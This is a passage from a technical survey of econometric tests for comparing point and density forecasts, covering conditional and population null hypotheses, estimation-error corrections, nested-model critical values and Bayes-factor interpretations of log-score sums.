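Their next result applies to any pair of point forecasts made from a rolling window, whatever the estimator. Both forecasts, and therefore their midpoint, depend only on data in the window. If the conditional mean of the outcome also depends on older data, it cannot always equal the midpoint, so the conditional null must be false. This rules out the null for many standard models, including moving-average processes, in which the best prediction uses the entire past.

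Giacomini and White had stated the midpoint condition themselves in 2003 and used it to simulate data. They computed two forecasts from US inflation figures, then generated artificial outcomes around the midpoint. They never included those outcomes in a later estimation window, so the simulation did not show that a series could satisfy the null while the models were being estimated from it.

For density forecasts in general, the conditional null requires the two densities to be equally far, in Kullback–Leibler distance, from the true conditional density at every forecast origin. This is still very demanding, but it does not always fix the conditional mean. If the densities are normal with different variances, the score difference contains the square of the outcome, so the null restricts a combination of the outcome's conditional mean and variance. The argument about older data therefore does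 not apply to every density comparison.

### What happens to the standard error

Giacomini and White's one-step statistic uses the ordinary variance without correcting for serial correlation, which is valid under the conditional null. The resulting standard error is wrong when two methods perform equally well only on average.

In the example with R = 25 and m = 0.2, neighbouring score differences have a correlation of only about −0.01, and the correlation shrinks to zero as the gap between them grows to 25 periods. Together, the 24 nonzero correlations still reduce the long-run variance to 68% of the ordinary variance. In large samples, a researcher who used the ordinary variance would reject a true null about 1.7% of the time instead of 5%.

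Zhu and Timmermann derive a formula for this ratio of variances in the same example, allowing shocks of any shape, and conclude that the ratio can approach one half as the window grows. Their derivation understates the fourth moment of a sum of shocks, and the correct limit is two thirds. The corrected formula also fits their simulations better. With mildly skewed shocks and a window of 30 observations, the published formula gives a rejection rate of 2.0%, while the corrected one gives 3.5%, which matches the rate they found in simulated runs of 20,000 forecasts.

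Skewness can cause an error in the opposite direction. Zhu and Timmermann simulated shocks with a long tail of large negative values and compared three tests of the unconditional null, which was true throughout. The table gives the tests' rejection rates at the 5% level with a window of 10 observations. For comparison, an exponential distribution has a skewness of 2.

| Skewness of shocks | Forecasts | Ordinary variance | Newey–West variance | Subsample t-test |
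|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.75 | 100 | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| −1.75 | 20,000 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| −6.2 | 100 | 17% | 16% | 5% |
| −6.2 | 20,000 | 21% | 8% | 5% |
| −33 | 100 | 42% | 38% | 9% |
| −33 | 20,000 | 56% | 22% | 6% |

The Newey–West column applies to the Amisano–Giacomini test. If both densities are normal with the same fixed variance, the log score difference is proportional to the difference in squared errors, so the two t-statistics are identical. The test is close to its intended size when skewness is moderate. With a skewness of −6.2, it rejects three times as often as it should in a sample of 100, though the error mostly disappears in a very large sample. The bottom rows describe shocks far more lopsided than most economic data, and for these even 20,000 forecasts are not enough to remove the error.

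Zhu and Timmermann also gave an example with an expanding sample, in which a forecast based on the average of all past outcomes is compared with one that shrinks towards zero at a matching rate. The two have equal expected accuracy at every forecast origin, but the test statistic's limiting distribution is not normal. If forecasting starts a fifth of the way through the sample, a test that uses the shortcut and a critical value of 1.96 rejects equal accuracy 20% of the time.

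### Comparing block averages

The subsample t-test in the table, which Zhu and Timmermann recommend for rolling windows, adapts a method by Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller. The researcher cuts the series of score differences into K consecutive blocks of equal length, averages each block, and runs an ordinary t-test on the K averages:

$$S_K = \frac{\sqrt{K}\;\bar d}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar d_k - \bar d)^2}}$$

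d̄ₖ is the average for block k, and d̄ is the average across all blocks. If the blocks are long, their averages are approximately normal and nearly independent, however much serial correlation there is within each block. The researcher can then use the spread of these averages to measure how much an average varies, without estimating the long-run variance. The critical value comes from a Student-t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

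This method requires the score differences to be stationary, whereas Giacomini and White's theory allows their distribution to change over time. It can also have little power. Zhu and Timmermann used two blocks in their simulations, which leaves one degree of freedom and a 5% critical value of 12.7. If the first forecasting method leads by an average of 0.04 per forecast in one half of the sample and 0.06 in the other, the statistic is 5.0 and the p-value is 0.13. Using more blocks would lower the critical value, but shorter blocks are less nearly independent. Zhu and Timmermann simulated the test's size but not its power, so their results do not show how much power is lost in exchange for better size.

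### When the conditional null does hold

Zhu and Timmermann's abstract states that the conditional null cannot be valid with a rolling window. Later that year McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power*, produced an exception. It uses the same pair of forecasts, zero and the average of the latest R outcomes, but a different process for the data. For one-step forecasts, each outcome is half the average of the previous R outcomes plus an independent normal shock:

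$$y_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The conditional mean is now exactly halfway between the forecasts, whatever the window contains. If both densities have the variance of the shock, the score difference is

$$d_{t+1} = \frac{\bar y_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}}{s^2}$$

Since nobody can predict the shock or, therefore, the score difference, the conditional null holds. The best prediction uses only the latest R outcomes, so older data would not improve it. McCracken gives a similar construction for the fixed scheme, centring every later outcome on half the average of the first R observations.

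McCracken does not claim that such processes occur in economic data. The length of the economy's memory has to equal the forecaster's window, so a process built for 75 observations violates the null if the forecaster uses 25. McCracken imagines Morgan Stanley and J.P. Morgan forecasting US inflation every month. Under the conditional null with squared errors, expected inflation would have to equal the average of their two forecasts every month. If the null also held between Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, then J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would have to issue identical forecasts, even though all three banks could easily be equally accurate on average without doing so.

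In McCracken's simulations, tests often failed to reject the implausible null when it was false. At a horizon of one period, the t-test rejected a true conditional null between 4% and 7% of the time. When the process had a memory of 75 observations and the forecaster used a window of 25, so that the null was false, it rejected in 10% of samples with 125 forecasts and 49% of samples with 1,000. With the memory and window lengths swapped, it rejected in only 8% and 7%, respectively. Adding the latest score difference as a predictor did not help in these cases. A researcher who fails to reject the null therefore has little reason to believe that the winner is unpredictable.

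McCracken accepts both the midpoint condition and the result about older data. His example disproves only the claim that rolling estimation makes the conditional null impossible. This changes little for applied work. A researcher without a special reason to believe the midpoint condition holds should still keep the autocovariances in the variance estimate, even at a horizon of one period. The dispute does not affect the unconditional null, which in the zero-versus-average example holds for independent data whenever m² = s²/R.

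Other null hypotheses lie between these two. Giacomini and White allow the researcher to condition on less than everything known at the origin, while Zhu and Timmermann restrict their proof to full information. Suppose the researcher in the example conditions only on an indicator that is independent of the outcomes. With m = 0.2 and R = 25, the expected score difference is then zero at every value of the indicator, although it is not zero given ȳ. Testing whether the indicator predicts which forecast will score better is still meaningful, but this test too needs a long-run variance, because past score differences are no longer part of the information.

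## The case for testing models at their limiting parameters

An economist who asks whether unemployment helps to predict inflation wants to learn about the economy, and the length of a forecaster's estimation window is no part of that question. If unemployment has even a small effect, a model that includes it is closer to the truth, although a forecaster with fifty observations may do better to leave it out. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, developed tests for questions of this kind. If d* is the score difference that two models would earn at their limiting parameter values, the null hypothesis is

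$$E[d^*] = 0$$

The population null is a hypothesis about the models at their limiting parameters. Researchers still have to use estimated parameters, but on this view estimation error is noise that the test must allow for and is not part of the null hypothesis.

Many economic hypotheses have this form. McCracken (1999), in *Asymptotics for Out of Sample Tests of Causality*, mentions studies of whether advertising helps to predict consumer spending and whether anything helps to predict exchange rates. If exchange-rate changes are unpredictable, a forecast of no change is as good as any model at its limiting parameters. A test of the forecasts as made cannot settle whether the changes are unpredictable, since the no-change forecast might win only because the rival model's parameters were estimated with error.

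The population null also suits expanding samples. Estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, so two forecasts with equal expected scores at one origin will generally have unequal expected scores at the next. The population null stays the same, and the estimates move closer to the parameter values it concerns.

### West's correction

Suppose the models have a single estimated parameter θ, with limiting value θ*. To a first approximation, the score difference that the researcher observes is

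$$\hat d_{t+h} \approx d^*_{t+h} + g_{t+h}\,(\hat\theta_t - \theta^*)$$

where g is the derivative of the score difference with respect to θ. The observed average therefore varies for two reasons: the outcomes are random, and so are the estimates. These two kinds of variation can also be correlated, because outcomes that the researcher first uses to score forecasts later enter the estimation sample. If G is the expected value of g, West's variance for √P times the average is

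$$\Omega = \omega_*^2 + 2\lambda_1 G C + \lambda_2 G^2 V$$

Here ω*² is the long-run variance of d*, V is the sample size times the large-sample variance of the estimate, and C is the long-run covariance between d* and each observation's contribution to the estimation error. The weights depend on the estimation scheme and on the ratio π = P/R. *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2010) gives them as follows.

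| Scheme | λ₁ | λ₂ | Values when P = R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 1 − ln(1 + π)/π | 2λ₁ | 0.31 and 0.61 |
| Rolling, P ≤ R | π/2 | π − π²/3 | 0.50 and 0.67 |
| Rolling, P > R | 1 − 1/(2π) | 1 − 1/(3π) | – |
| Fixed | 0 | π | 0 and 1 |

A test for bias illustrates the correction. Suppose outcomes are independent with variance s², a forecaster predicts each one with the average of past outcomes, and a researcher tests whether the mean forecast error is zero. The forecast error replaces the score difference, so G is −1 and the other three quantities all equal s². The variance is then s²(1 − 2λ₁ + λ₂). When P = R, this equals s² under the expanding scheme, 2s²/3 under the rolling scheme and 2s² under the fixed scheme. In this last case, a test at the 5% level that ignored estimation error would reject a true null about 17% of the time.

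Under the expanding scheme, the two correction terms in this example cancel exactly. The correction also vanishes when P is very small relative to R, because both weights then go to zero. Demetrescu and colleagues use this in their test for forecasts from undisclosed methods. The test averages loss differences over stretches much shorter than the estimation sample, so that estimation error is negligible within each stretch, and takes the largest average in absolute value. Their theory covers losses that are powers of the forecast error, such as squared errors, but does not extend to log scores in general.

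### Maximum likelihood and the log score

The most useful case for the Amisano–Giacomini test is G = 0. Maximum-likelihood estimates converge to the parameter values that maximise each model's expected log score, so the expected gradient is zero at those values, even if the model is wrong. Small estimation errors then have no first-order effect on the average score difference, and Ω reduces to ω*², the ordinary long-run variance.

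If two models remain distinct at their limiting parameters, researchers can estimate both by maximum likelihood on an expanding sample, calculate the Amisano–Giacomini statistic as usual, and compare it with normal critical values. This procedure relies on West's theorem rather than Giacomini and White's and, unlike theirs, requires stationary data.

The gradient is zero only if the score used for evaluation matches the one used for estimation. If a researcher fits models by ordinary maximum likelihood and compares them with a weighted log score that emphasises the tails, the gradient is usually not zero. The same problem can arise when a forecaster fits a model to one-period changes and iterates it to forecast a year ahead, because the estimates maximise the one-period score. Data revisions can also cause this problem. Clark and McCracken report that estimation error affects the variance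 when revisions remove measurement error from the first release, even if the researcher estimates and evaluates the models with the same loss.

Estimation error can matter even when the gradient is zero. The loss of roughly 1/(2t) per extra coefficient at origin t adds up to about ½ ln(T/R) as the sample expands from R to T = R + P observations. With R = 100 and T = 200, the total is 0.35 per coefficient. Suppose the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 and no serial correlation, so that their sum over 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of 5. One extra coefficient then shifts the t-statistic by only 0.07, but twenty shift it by 1.4. With twenty, a two-sided test at the 5% level would reject about 28% of the time even if the models were equally close to the truth. West's theorem does not rule out this distortion, because it holds the number of parameters fixed while the samples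 grow.

### When the models coincide

The argument from maximum likelihood also holds only if ω*² is positive. ω*² is zero if one model contains the other and the true values of the extra parameters are zero, because the two models are then identical at their limiting parameters.

The zero-versus-average example shows what happens to the test. Let the true mean be zero and the variance 1, and let the averaging forecaster use all observations so far. The score difference, averaging forecast minus zero forecast, is

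$$d_{t+1} = y_{t+1}\,\bar y_t - \tfrac{1}{2}\bar y_t^2$$

Its expected value at origin t is −1/(2t), so the sum of the score differences has an expected value of

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=R}^{T-1}\frac{1}{t} \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(T/R)$$

With distinct models, the standard deviation of this sum grows in proportion to √P. Here it stays near √(1 − R/T), which is always below 1. If R = 100 and T = 200, the sum has a mean of −0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Both figures are almost the same if R = 1,000 and T = 2,000, even with ten times as many forecasts. The average score difference therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/P. The estimated variance also shrinks, because each score difference gets smaller as the estimated mean approaches zero. The numerator and denominator of the t-statistic both approach zero, so its limit depends on how they vary together.

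For one-step forecasts and the ordinary variance, the statistic is approximately

$$\text{t-statistic} \approx \frac{\sum y_{t+1}\bar y_t}{D} - \frac{D}{2}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum \bar y_t^2}$$

With an expanding sample, D stays random however long the sample, because successive averages share most of their data. If the first few outcomes happen to be high, the estimated mean is too high for many periods afterwards. The limiting distribution is therefore not normal, and the second term shifts it to the left. McCracken derived the limit for any number of extra parameters, in terms of Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. If B is a Brownian motion and ρ = R/T, the limit with one extra parameter is

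$$\frac{\int_\rho^1 \frac{B(r)}{r}\,dB(r) - \frac{1}{2}\int_\rho^1 \frac{B(r)^2}{r^2}\,dr}{\sqrt{\int_\rho^1 \frac{B(r)^2}{r^2}\,dr}}$$

The same distribution applies to squared errors and log scores, provided the forecaster estimates the parameters with the same measure used for evaluation.

### The direction of the error

When nested models are evaluated at their limiting parameters, the larger one can never forecast worse than the smaller one. Researchers who test the population null therefore use a one-sided test, which rejects only if the larger model forecasts better by a large enough margin. Under the null, the test statistic's distribution lies to the left of the normal, so a test with normal critical values rejects too rarely.

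Clark and McCracken measured the error with simulated data modelled on US inflation, comparing a small model with versions that added one or three irrelevant predictors. They used rolling windows but report similar results for expanding samples. With a window of 100 observations and 100 forecasts, a one-sided test at the 10% level rejected in 1.4% of samples with one extra predictor and 0.5% with three. In the 48 sets of one-step simulations in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* (Clark and West, 2005), the median rejection rate at the same nominal level was below 1%.

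Using normal critical values lowers the test's power. Clark and McCracken simulated data in which a single extra predictor had a real effect, and made 300 forecasts from windows of 100 observations. The test rejected the null hypothesis in 67% of samples with normal critical values, compared with 98% with critical values designed for nested models.

The Newey–West estimator can make the test even more conservative. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, show that when two models coincide and the number of lags grows with the sample size, the estimated standard error shrinks more slowly than the average score difference. The t-statistic then goes to zero, and in large samples the test almost never rejects.

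A two-sided test can also err in the other direction. Amisano and Giacomini's test also rejects when the statistic is far below zero, which happens if the larger model has many useless parameters and forecasts badly. The smaller model did give better forecasts in that case, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that it is closer to the truth at the limiting parameters.

### Critical values for nested models

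One remedy is to keep the statistic and change the critical values. McCracken tabulated them by simulation for the t-statistic and for the sum of the loss differences, scaled to remove the units of the loss. For log scores, the scaled sum is the sum of the score differences. With one extra parameter, an expanding sample and P/R = 0.4, the 5% critical value is 1.298 for squared errors and half that, 0.649, for log scores. The larger model therefore needs to gain only 0.649 in total across all the forecasts for a researcher to reject the population null.

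The critical value can be negative. With twenty extra parameters and fifty times as many forecasts as initial observations, McCracken's 5% critical value is −64 for squared errors, or −32 for log scores. If the twenty parameters were useless, we would expect the larger model's total log score to be about 39 lower than the smaller model's. If it is only 20 lower, that is evidence that some of the parameters belong in the model, even though the smaller model forecast better.

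These critical values apply to one-step forecasts and require the gradients of the larger model's score to be unpredictable and to have the variance that a correct likelihood implies. They may be inaccurate for a density model with the wrong tails.

For linear regressions and squared errors, Clark and McCracken replace the tables with a bootstrap, which also handles forecasts several periods ahead. The researcher fits the smaller model to the full sample and keeps its fitted values, then fits the larger model and keeps its residuals. The researcher then multiplies the residuals by independent standard normal draws and adds the results to the fitted values, which gives an artificial sample in which the extra predictors have no effect. For multi-period forecasts, the researcher first fits a moving-average model to the residuals to preserve the serial correlation that overlapping horizons create.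 Repeating the whole forecasting exercise on many such samples gives the distribution of the statistic under the population null. At a nominal 10% level, tests using this method rejected the null in 9.4% to 12.6% of the simulated samples.

Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, adapted the bootstrap to the finite-sample null, including for expanding samples. They treat the extra predictors as weak, with coefficients that shrink in proportion to 1/√R. Estimation error shrinks at the same rate, so the two can remain in balance as the sample grows. In the zero-versus-average example with an expanding sample, the forecasts are equally accurate on average over the evaluation period if

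$$m^2 = \frac{s^2\,\ln(T/R)}{P}$$

With s = 1, R = 25 and T = 100, this gives m = 0.136, compared with 0.2 for a rolling window of 25. The zero forecast is then better up to about origin 54, after which the averaging forecast is better.

To impose this balance, the researcher generates artificial data from the larger model, with the extra coefficients constrained to the size at which the two forecasts are equally accurate on average. The method is valid in large samples for one extra predictor at any horizon. With several extra predictors, the proof covers only one-step forecasts whose errors have constant variance. In Clark and McCracken's simulations with rolling windows, the rejection rate of a nominal 10% test stayed between 9% and 12% with one extra predictor, but reached 17% with three predictors, 150 forecasts and a window of 50 observations.

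The same simulations show why the choice of null hypothesis matters. When the researchers set the coefficients to make the forecasts equally accurate, the bootstrap for the population null rejected in up to 51% of samples with one extra predictor and 80% with three. These rejections were correct, because the extra predictors did have an effect, but they were not evidence that the larger model forecast better.

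### Tests that stay close to normal

Other methods change the statistic so that researchers can keep normal critical values. Clark and West add back the average squared difference between the two forecasts, which offsets the larger model's expected loss from estimation error. In the example, this means removing the term −½ȳ² from the score difference and testing whether yȳ has a mean of zero. With an expanding sample, the adjusted statistic is not exactly normal, but the median rejection rate in their one-step simulations was about 8% at a nominal 10%.

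*A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (Pitarakis, 2020) compares the models' mean squared errors over slightly different periods. For example, a researcher might average the smaller model's squared errors over 100 forecasts and the larger model's over the first 90. Even if both models make identical errors, the averages differ because one includes ten errors that the other omits. The variance therefore stays positive, and the statistic is normal in large samples. The method works with expanding samples and very persistent predictors, but it leaves out some of one model's forecasts. The encompassing test in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) avoids the zero variance without discarding data. It tests whether the larger model's forecasts contain information that the smaller model's lack.

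Overlapping models that are not nested pose a further difficulty. The unemployment and oil-price models of inflation may be equally close to the truth because both variables help equally or because neither helps. The ordinary statistic is normal in the first case but generally not in the second, and the researcher does not know which applies. Corradi and colleagues solve this by adding artificial noise:

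$$\frac{\sqrt{P}\,\bar d + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt P}\sum e_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2 + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{P}\sum e_t^2}}$$

Each e is an independent standard normal draw, and the constant η shrinks slowly as the sample grows. If η is 0.05 and the estimated long-run standard deviation is 0.25, the noise raises the variance by only about 4%. With the same η, if the models nearly coincide and the standard deviation is 0.005, the noise accounts for 99% of the variance, and the statistic is close to normal because the noise is normal. Corradi and colleagues give a formula for choosing η from the data, which balances the loss of power when the models differ against the size distortion when they coincide.

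The drawback is that two researchers with the same data can reach different conclusions. When the models coincide, the result depends almost entirely on the random draws, so about 5% of researchers would reject at the 5% level. Corradi and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could repeat the test with several sets of draws and reject only if every repetition rejects. With three sets, the chance of rejection when the models coincide falls to about one in 8,000, but the test also loses some power.

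Few of these methods cover log scores.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Measures of accuracy covered |
|---|---|---|
| McCracken's critical values | Population, nested models | Log scores and squared errors, one step ahead |
| Clark and McCracken's bootstraps | Population or finite-sample, nested models | Squared errors |
| Clark and West's adjustment | Population, nested models | Squared errors |
| Pitarakis's unequal periods | Population, nested models | Squared errors |
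| Corradi and colleagues' added noise | Population, any pair of models | Losses that depend only on the forecast error |

The distinction does not matter for normal densities with the same known variance, but most density models also estimate the variance or the shape of the distribution. When such models are nested and forecast several periods ahead, none of the methods in the table provides a proven test based on log scores.

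### Is an out-of-sample test worth the trouble?

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, question whether researchers should test the population null out of sample at all. A Wald statistic divides the square of an estimate by its variance. In the zero-versus-average example, the Wald statistic for a zero mean after t observations is W_t = tȳ_t², and a little algebra gives

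$$2d_{t+1} = W_{t+1} - W_t - \frac{(y_{t+1}-\bar y_t)^2}{t+1}$$

When the researcher adds up the score differences, all the intermediate Wald statistics cancel:

$$\sum d_{t+1} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[W_T - W_R - \ln(T/R)\right]$$

Apart from a constant, the out-of-sample result is half the difference between a Wald statistic from the full sample and one from the first R observations. Hansen and Timmermann proved the corresponding result for squared errors from any two nested linear regressions on expanding samples. In simulated samples of 200 observations, the correlation between the two sides of their equation ranged from 0.93 to 0.98.

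Their result also simplifies the critical values. With one extra parameter, the sum of the log score differences in the example has the limiting distribution

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sqrt{1-R/T}\,(Z_1^2 - Z_2^2) - \ln(T/R)\right]$$

where the two Zs are independent standard normal variables. For P/R = 0.4 this gives a 5% critical value of 0.68, close to McCracken's simulated 0.649.

The objection, like Inoue and Kilian's, concerns power. The full-sample Wald statistic tests whether the extra parameters are zero, and subtracting the statistic for the first R observations discards part of the evidence. Suppose the true mean is 0.2, with R = 100 and T = 200. A full-sample Wald test at the 5% level rejects a zero mean 81% of the time, while a test based on the sum of the score differences, with the correct critical value, rejects it about 63% of the time. The Wald test needs only about 131 observations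 to reach 63%. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that starting the forecasts three quarters of the way through the sample instead of one quarter reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the data. The Wald test is also easier to adapt to errors whose variance changes over time.

This is a serious objection to testing nested regressions out of sample when the only question is whether a coefficient is zero. Hansen and Timmermann accept that out-of-sample comparisons are useful for measuring how much estimation error harms real forecasts, which is Giacomini and White's question, and that they are less likely to favor a model found by searching through many. Clark and McCracken think the best argument for out-of-sample testing is that a sequence of forecasts can reveal changes in predictive ability over time that a full-sample test cannot detect. That argument applies when the economy is unstable,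 but the population null compares the models at a single set of limiting parameters.

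## Two practical views: the p-value as a rough guide, and the score sum as evidence

Researchers who forecast with large models on expanding samples often have no test proven valid for that setting. Many still compute the Amisano–Giacomini or Diebold–Mariano statistic to judge whether a gain in average log score is more than luck, and treat the p-value as approximate. Bayesian forecasters can instead add up the score differences and read the total as evidence for one model over the other. This requires no theory of how the average difference varies from sample to sample.

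### Taking the forecasts as given

Diebold offers the simplest justification for using the statistic, which is to treat the forecasts themselves as the data. It then does not matter how the models were estimated, provided that the score differences behave stably over time. A researcher can plot these differences to look for trends and breaks.

Diebold makes this claim only for comparing forecasts. In the version of his article published in 2015, he writes that the test was not intended for comparing models, and that simpler and more compelling full-sample procedures exist for that purpose.

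Hansen and Timmermann's *Comment*, a reply printed with Diebold's article, notes that survey forecasts are scarce and that the test has succeeded because researchers use it to compare models they re-estimate themselves. In those comparisons the researcher knows the estimation scheme, which affects the critical values under the population null. It is also hard to assume that the differences are well behaved when the sample expands. Zhu and Timmermann showed this with an example in which two forecasts are equally accurate but the test statistic is not normally distributed.

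Hansen and Timmermann nevertheless defend out-of-sample tests with standard critical values, because they are hard to pass by searching through many models. They simulated 50 outcomes that no predictor could explain, then searched all regressions with a fixed number of predictors. In sample, the best regression drawn from 25 candidate predictors beat the no-predictor benchmark by a "significant" margin more than 70% of the time. Out of sample, with four predictors in each regression, the chance of such a result did not reach 5% until the search covered 4,845 regressions.

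This protection comes from the larger models' estimation error, so it weakens if the researcher corrects for that error, as Clark and West do. It also does not cover the choice of when forecasting starts. Hansen and Timmermann found that searching over start dates could raise the rejection rate from 5% to more than 20%.

### A cautious application

Clark (2009), in *Real-Time Density Forecasts from VARs with Stochastic Volatility*, used the Amisano–Giacomini test more carefully than most. The study forecast US output growth, unemployment, inflation and the federal funds rate (the Federal Reserve's main policy rate) from 1985 to the third quarter of 2008, using the data available at the time of each forecast. The models were Bayesian vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all of them. One had a steady-state prior, which pulls long-run forecasts towards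 values set in advance, such as 3% for output growth. Another added stochastic volatility, which lets the typical size of shocks drift over time.

Clark estimated every vector autoregression both on an expanding sample that started in 1961 and on a rolling window of 80 quarters. He offered the p-values for score differences as a "rough gauge" and computed them only for pairs of models estimated on the rolling window, because Amisano and Giacomini's theory requires a rolling sample. The table shows how much the average score improved when Clark added stochastic volatility to the steady-state model. The last column, calculated from his average scores, gives the gain for the expanding sample, a difference he did not test.

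| Horizon | Gain, rolling | p-value | Gain, expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.180 | 0.000 | 1.429 |
| Two quarters | 0.803 | 0.021 | 0.854 |
| One year | 0.352 | 0.393 | 0.217 |
| Two years | 0.641 | 0.106 | 0.327 |

Clark reverses the sign of the log score, so lower is better, and also appears to double it. If four independent normal forecasts had standard deviations equal to the root mean squared errors of Clark's rolling stochastic-volatility model at the one-quarter horizon, minus the log of their joint density would average about 3.6, roughly half the 7.345 that Clark reports. In ordinary log-score units, the gain at that horizon is about 0.59, which means that the density at the outcome was about 80% higher on geometric average. Doubling the scores doubles both the mean difference and its standard error, so the p-values do not change.

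The gain at short horizons arose because US economic volatility fell sharply in the mid-1980s, and models with constant variance kept producing forecasts that were too wide. At one quarter, the rolling steady-state model's 70% intervals contained between 74% and 91% of outcomes, depending on the variable. With stochastic volatility, the range was 71% to 79%.

Clark concluded that stochastic volatility significantly improves density forecasts, more convincingly at short horizons. The one-quarter result holds even if the standard error is somewhat wrong. Clark used the ordinary variance at that horizon, which is right only if the score differences are uncorrelated, but the p-value rounds to 0.000, which implies a t-statistic of at least 3.48 in a two-sided test. The result would lose significance at the 5% level only if the long-run variance were more than three times the ordinary variance.

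The one-year result is much less informative. Again assuming a two-sided test, its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.41, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to 1.16. The data are compatible with a gain almost as large as the one at one quarter.

Clark was more permissive with point forecasts. He compared squared errors with those of a simple autoregression, using normal critical values for both expanding and rolling samples, and cited simulations by Clark and McCracken in support. In those simulations, the normal distribution was a "conservative guide" for nested models under the finite-sample null. The test rejected a true null slightly too rarely and had slightly less power than a bootstrap, which Clark could not use with Bayesian vector autoregressions. The simulations support using normal critical values for squared errors, but they do not show how a test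 of log scores behaves, because a few outcomes in the tails can dominate a log-score average. The journal version of the study is Clark (2011), *Real-Time Density Forecasts From Bayesian Vector Autoregressions With Stochastic Volatility*.

### How later studies report the test

Some later authors apply the test to expanding samples but warn about the p-values. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), for example, uses Giacomini and White's tests to evaluate forecasts up to eight quarters ahead, made from samples that expand until 2021. It describes the p-values as "only indicative" because the models do not use a fixed rolling window. The warning is accurate, but it leaves out whether the p-values are likely to be too high or too low. The paper also emphasises weighted log scores, citing Amisano and Giacomini. These scores can favour a wrong density over the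 true one even when the p-value is exact.

Other authors report significance in the conventional way. *Sequential Learning and Economic Benefits from Dynamic Term Structure Models* (2022) uses one-sided Diebold–Mariano tests to compare log scores for bond returns at horizons of 1 to 12 months, and marks significance with one, two or three stars.

Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, forecast 20 US series on an expanding sample. They report Diebold–Mariano p-values for squared errors and a model confidence set for log scores. The set is a group of models meant to contain the best one with a chosen probability, here 90%, and they find it by resampling blocks of past losses. This method also takes the forecasts as given, because the resampling does not re-estimate the models. The set excluded the benchmark model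 for only one of the 20 series at one quarter ahead and two at four quarters.

Their p-values for separate periods need more caution. Hiraki and colleagues report that some of their models forecast wages significantly better than the benchmark during the financial crisis, with p-values as low as 0.037. They define the crisis as 2008 and 2009, which gives only eight quarterly outcomes. Little theory supports a normal approximation for an average of eight differences under any estimation scheme. Hiraki and colleagues also tested many combinations of model, series and period.

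*Reading the Room with AI* (2026) tests whether the Federal Reserve's policy deliberations help to predict the risk of low growth. Its main caution concerns the number of forecasts. The study uses an expanding sample and has 70 outcomes at a four-quarter horizon, which it counts as about twenty independent observations. It compares quantile forecasts instead of log scores, applies a small-sample correction to the t-statistic, and checks it with a bootstrap. It also specifies two tests in advance and adjusts the p-values where several predictors are put through the same test. These steps limit false positives from overlapping horizons and from searching across predictors and tests. Both problems are separate from the effect of expanding estimation.

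### The sum of score differences as a Bayes factor

Geweke and Amisano (2010), in *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns*, compared five models of daily S&P 500 returns by their predictive likelihoods, the densities the models gave to the outcomes. They call this comparison inherently Bayesian and distinguish it from the frequentist exercise of checking whether outcomes fall in each part of a forecast distribution as often as the distribution predicts.

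The Bayesian comparison rests on the rule that a joint probability is a product of conditional ones. A model's density for all the outcomes from R + 1 to T equals its density for the first of them, times its density for the next one given the first, and so on. If each forecast is for one period ahead and uses all the data so far, the logarithm of this product is the model's total log score. For two models M₁ and M₂,

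$$\sum_{t=R}^{T-1} d_{t+1} = \log\frac{p(y_{R+1},\dots,y_T \mid y_1,\dots,y_R, M_1)}{p(y_{R+1},\dots,y_T \mid y_1,\dots,y_R, M_2)}$$

The ratio on the right is the predictive Bayes factor, the number by which someone should multiply the odds on M₁ against M₂ after seeing the new outcomes. In the earlier example of 100 forecasts with a mean score difference of 0.05, the sum is 5 and the Bayes factor is e⁵, or about 148. Someone who considered the models equally probable after the first R observations should now give odds of about 148 to 1 on M₁. If the odds had been 10 to 1 against M₁, they would now be about 15 to 1 in its favour.

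The calculation requires no long-run variance or limit theorem, and it suits an expanding estimation sample, which Amisano and Giacomini's theory excludes. A Bayes factor between the two models requires such a sample because each predictive density must average over the parameter values that remain plausible given all the data so far. With a rolling window, or with a single estimate plugged into the density, the sum still compares how well two forecasting methods predicted the data, but it no longer compares the two models with their priors.

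The score sum involves no division by zero when models are nested. In the zero-versus-average example with a true mean of zero, suppose the averaging forecaster also allows for uncertainty about the mean, starting from a flat prior. With R = 100 and T = 200, the expected sum of score differences is still −0.35, which corresponds to odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favor of the correct, smaller model. The Bayes factor is valid here, but it provides weak evidence.

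Priors matter more if the researcher scores forecasts from the first observation. With a normal prior for the mean that has a standard deviation of 100, the averaging forecaster's first forecast is extremely wide. If the first outcome is near zero, the forecaster loses about 4.6 in log score, which would reduce odds of 148 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. Treating the first R observations as a training sample avoids most of this sensitivity, but it also leaves out the evidence those observations provide about the models. The full Bayes factor is the predictive one multiplied by the Bayes factor from the training sample.

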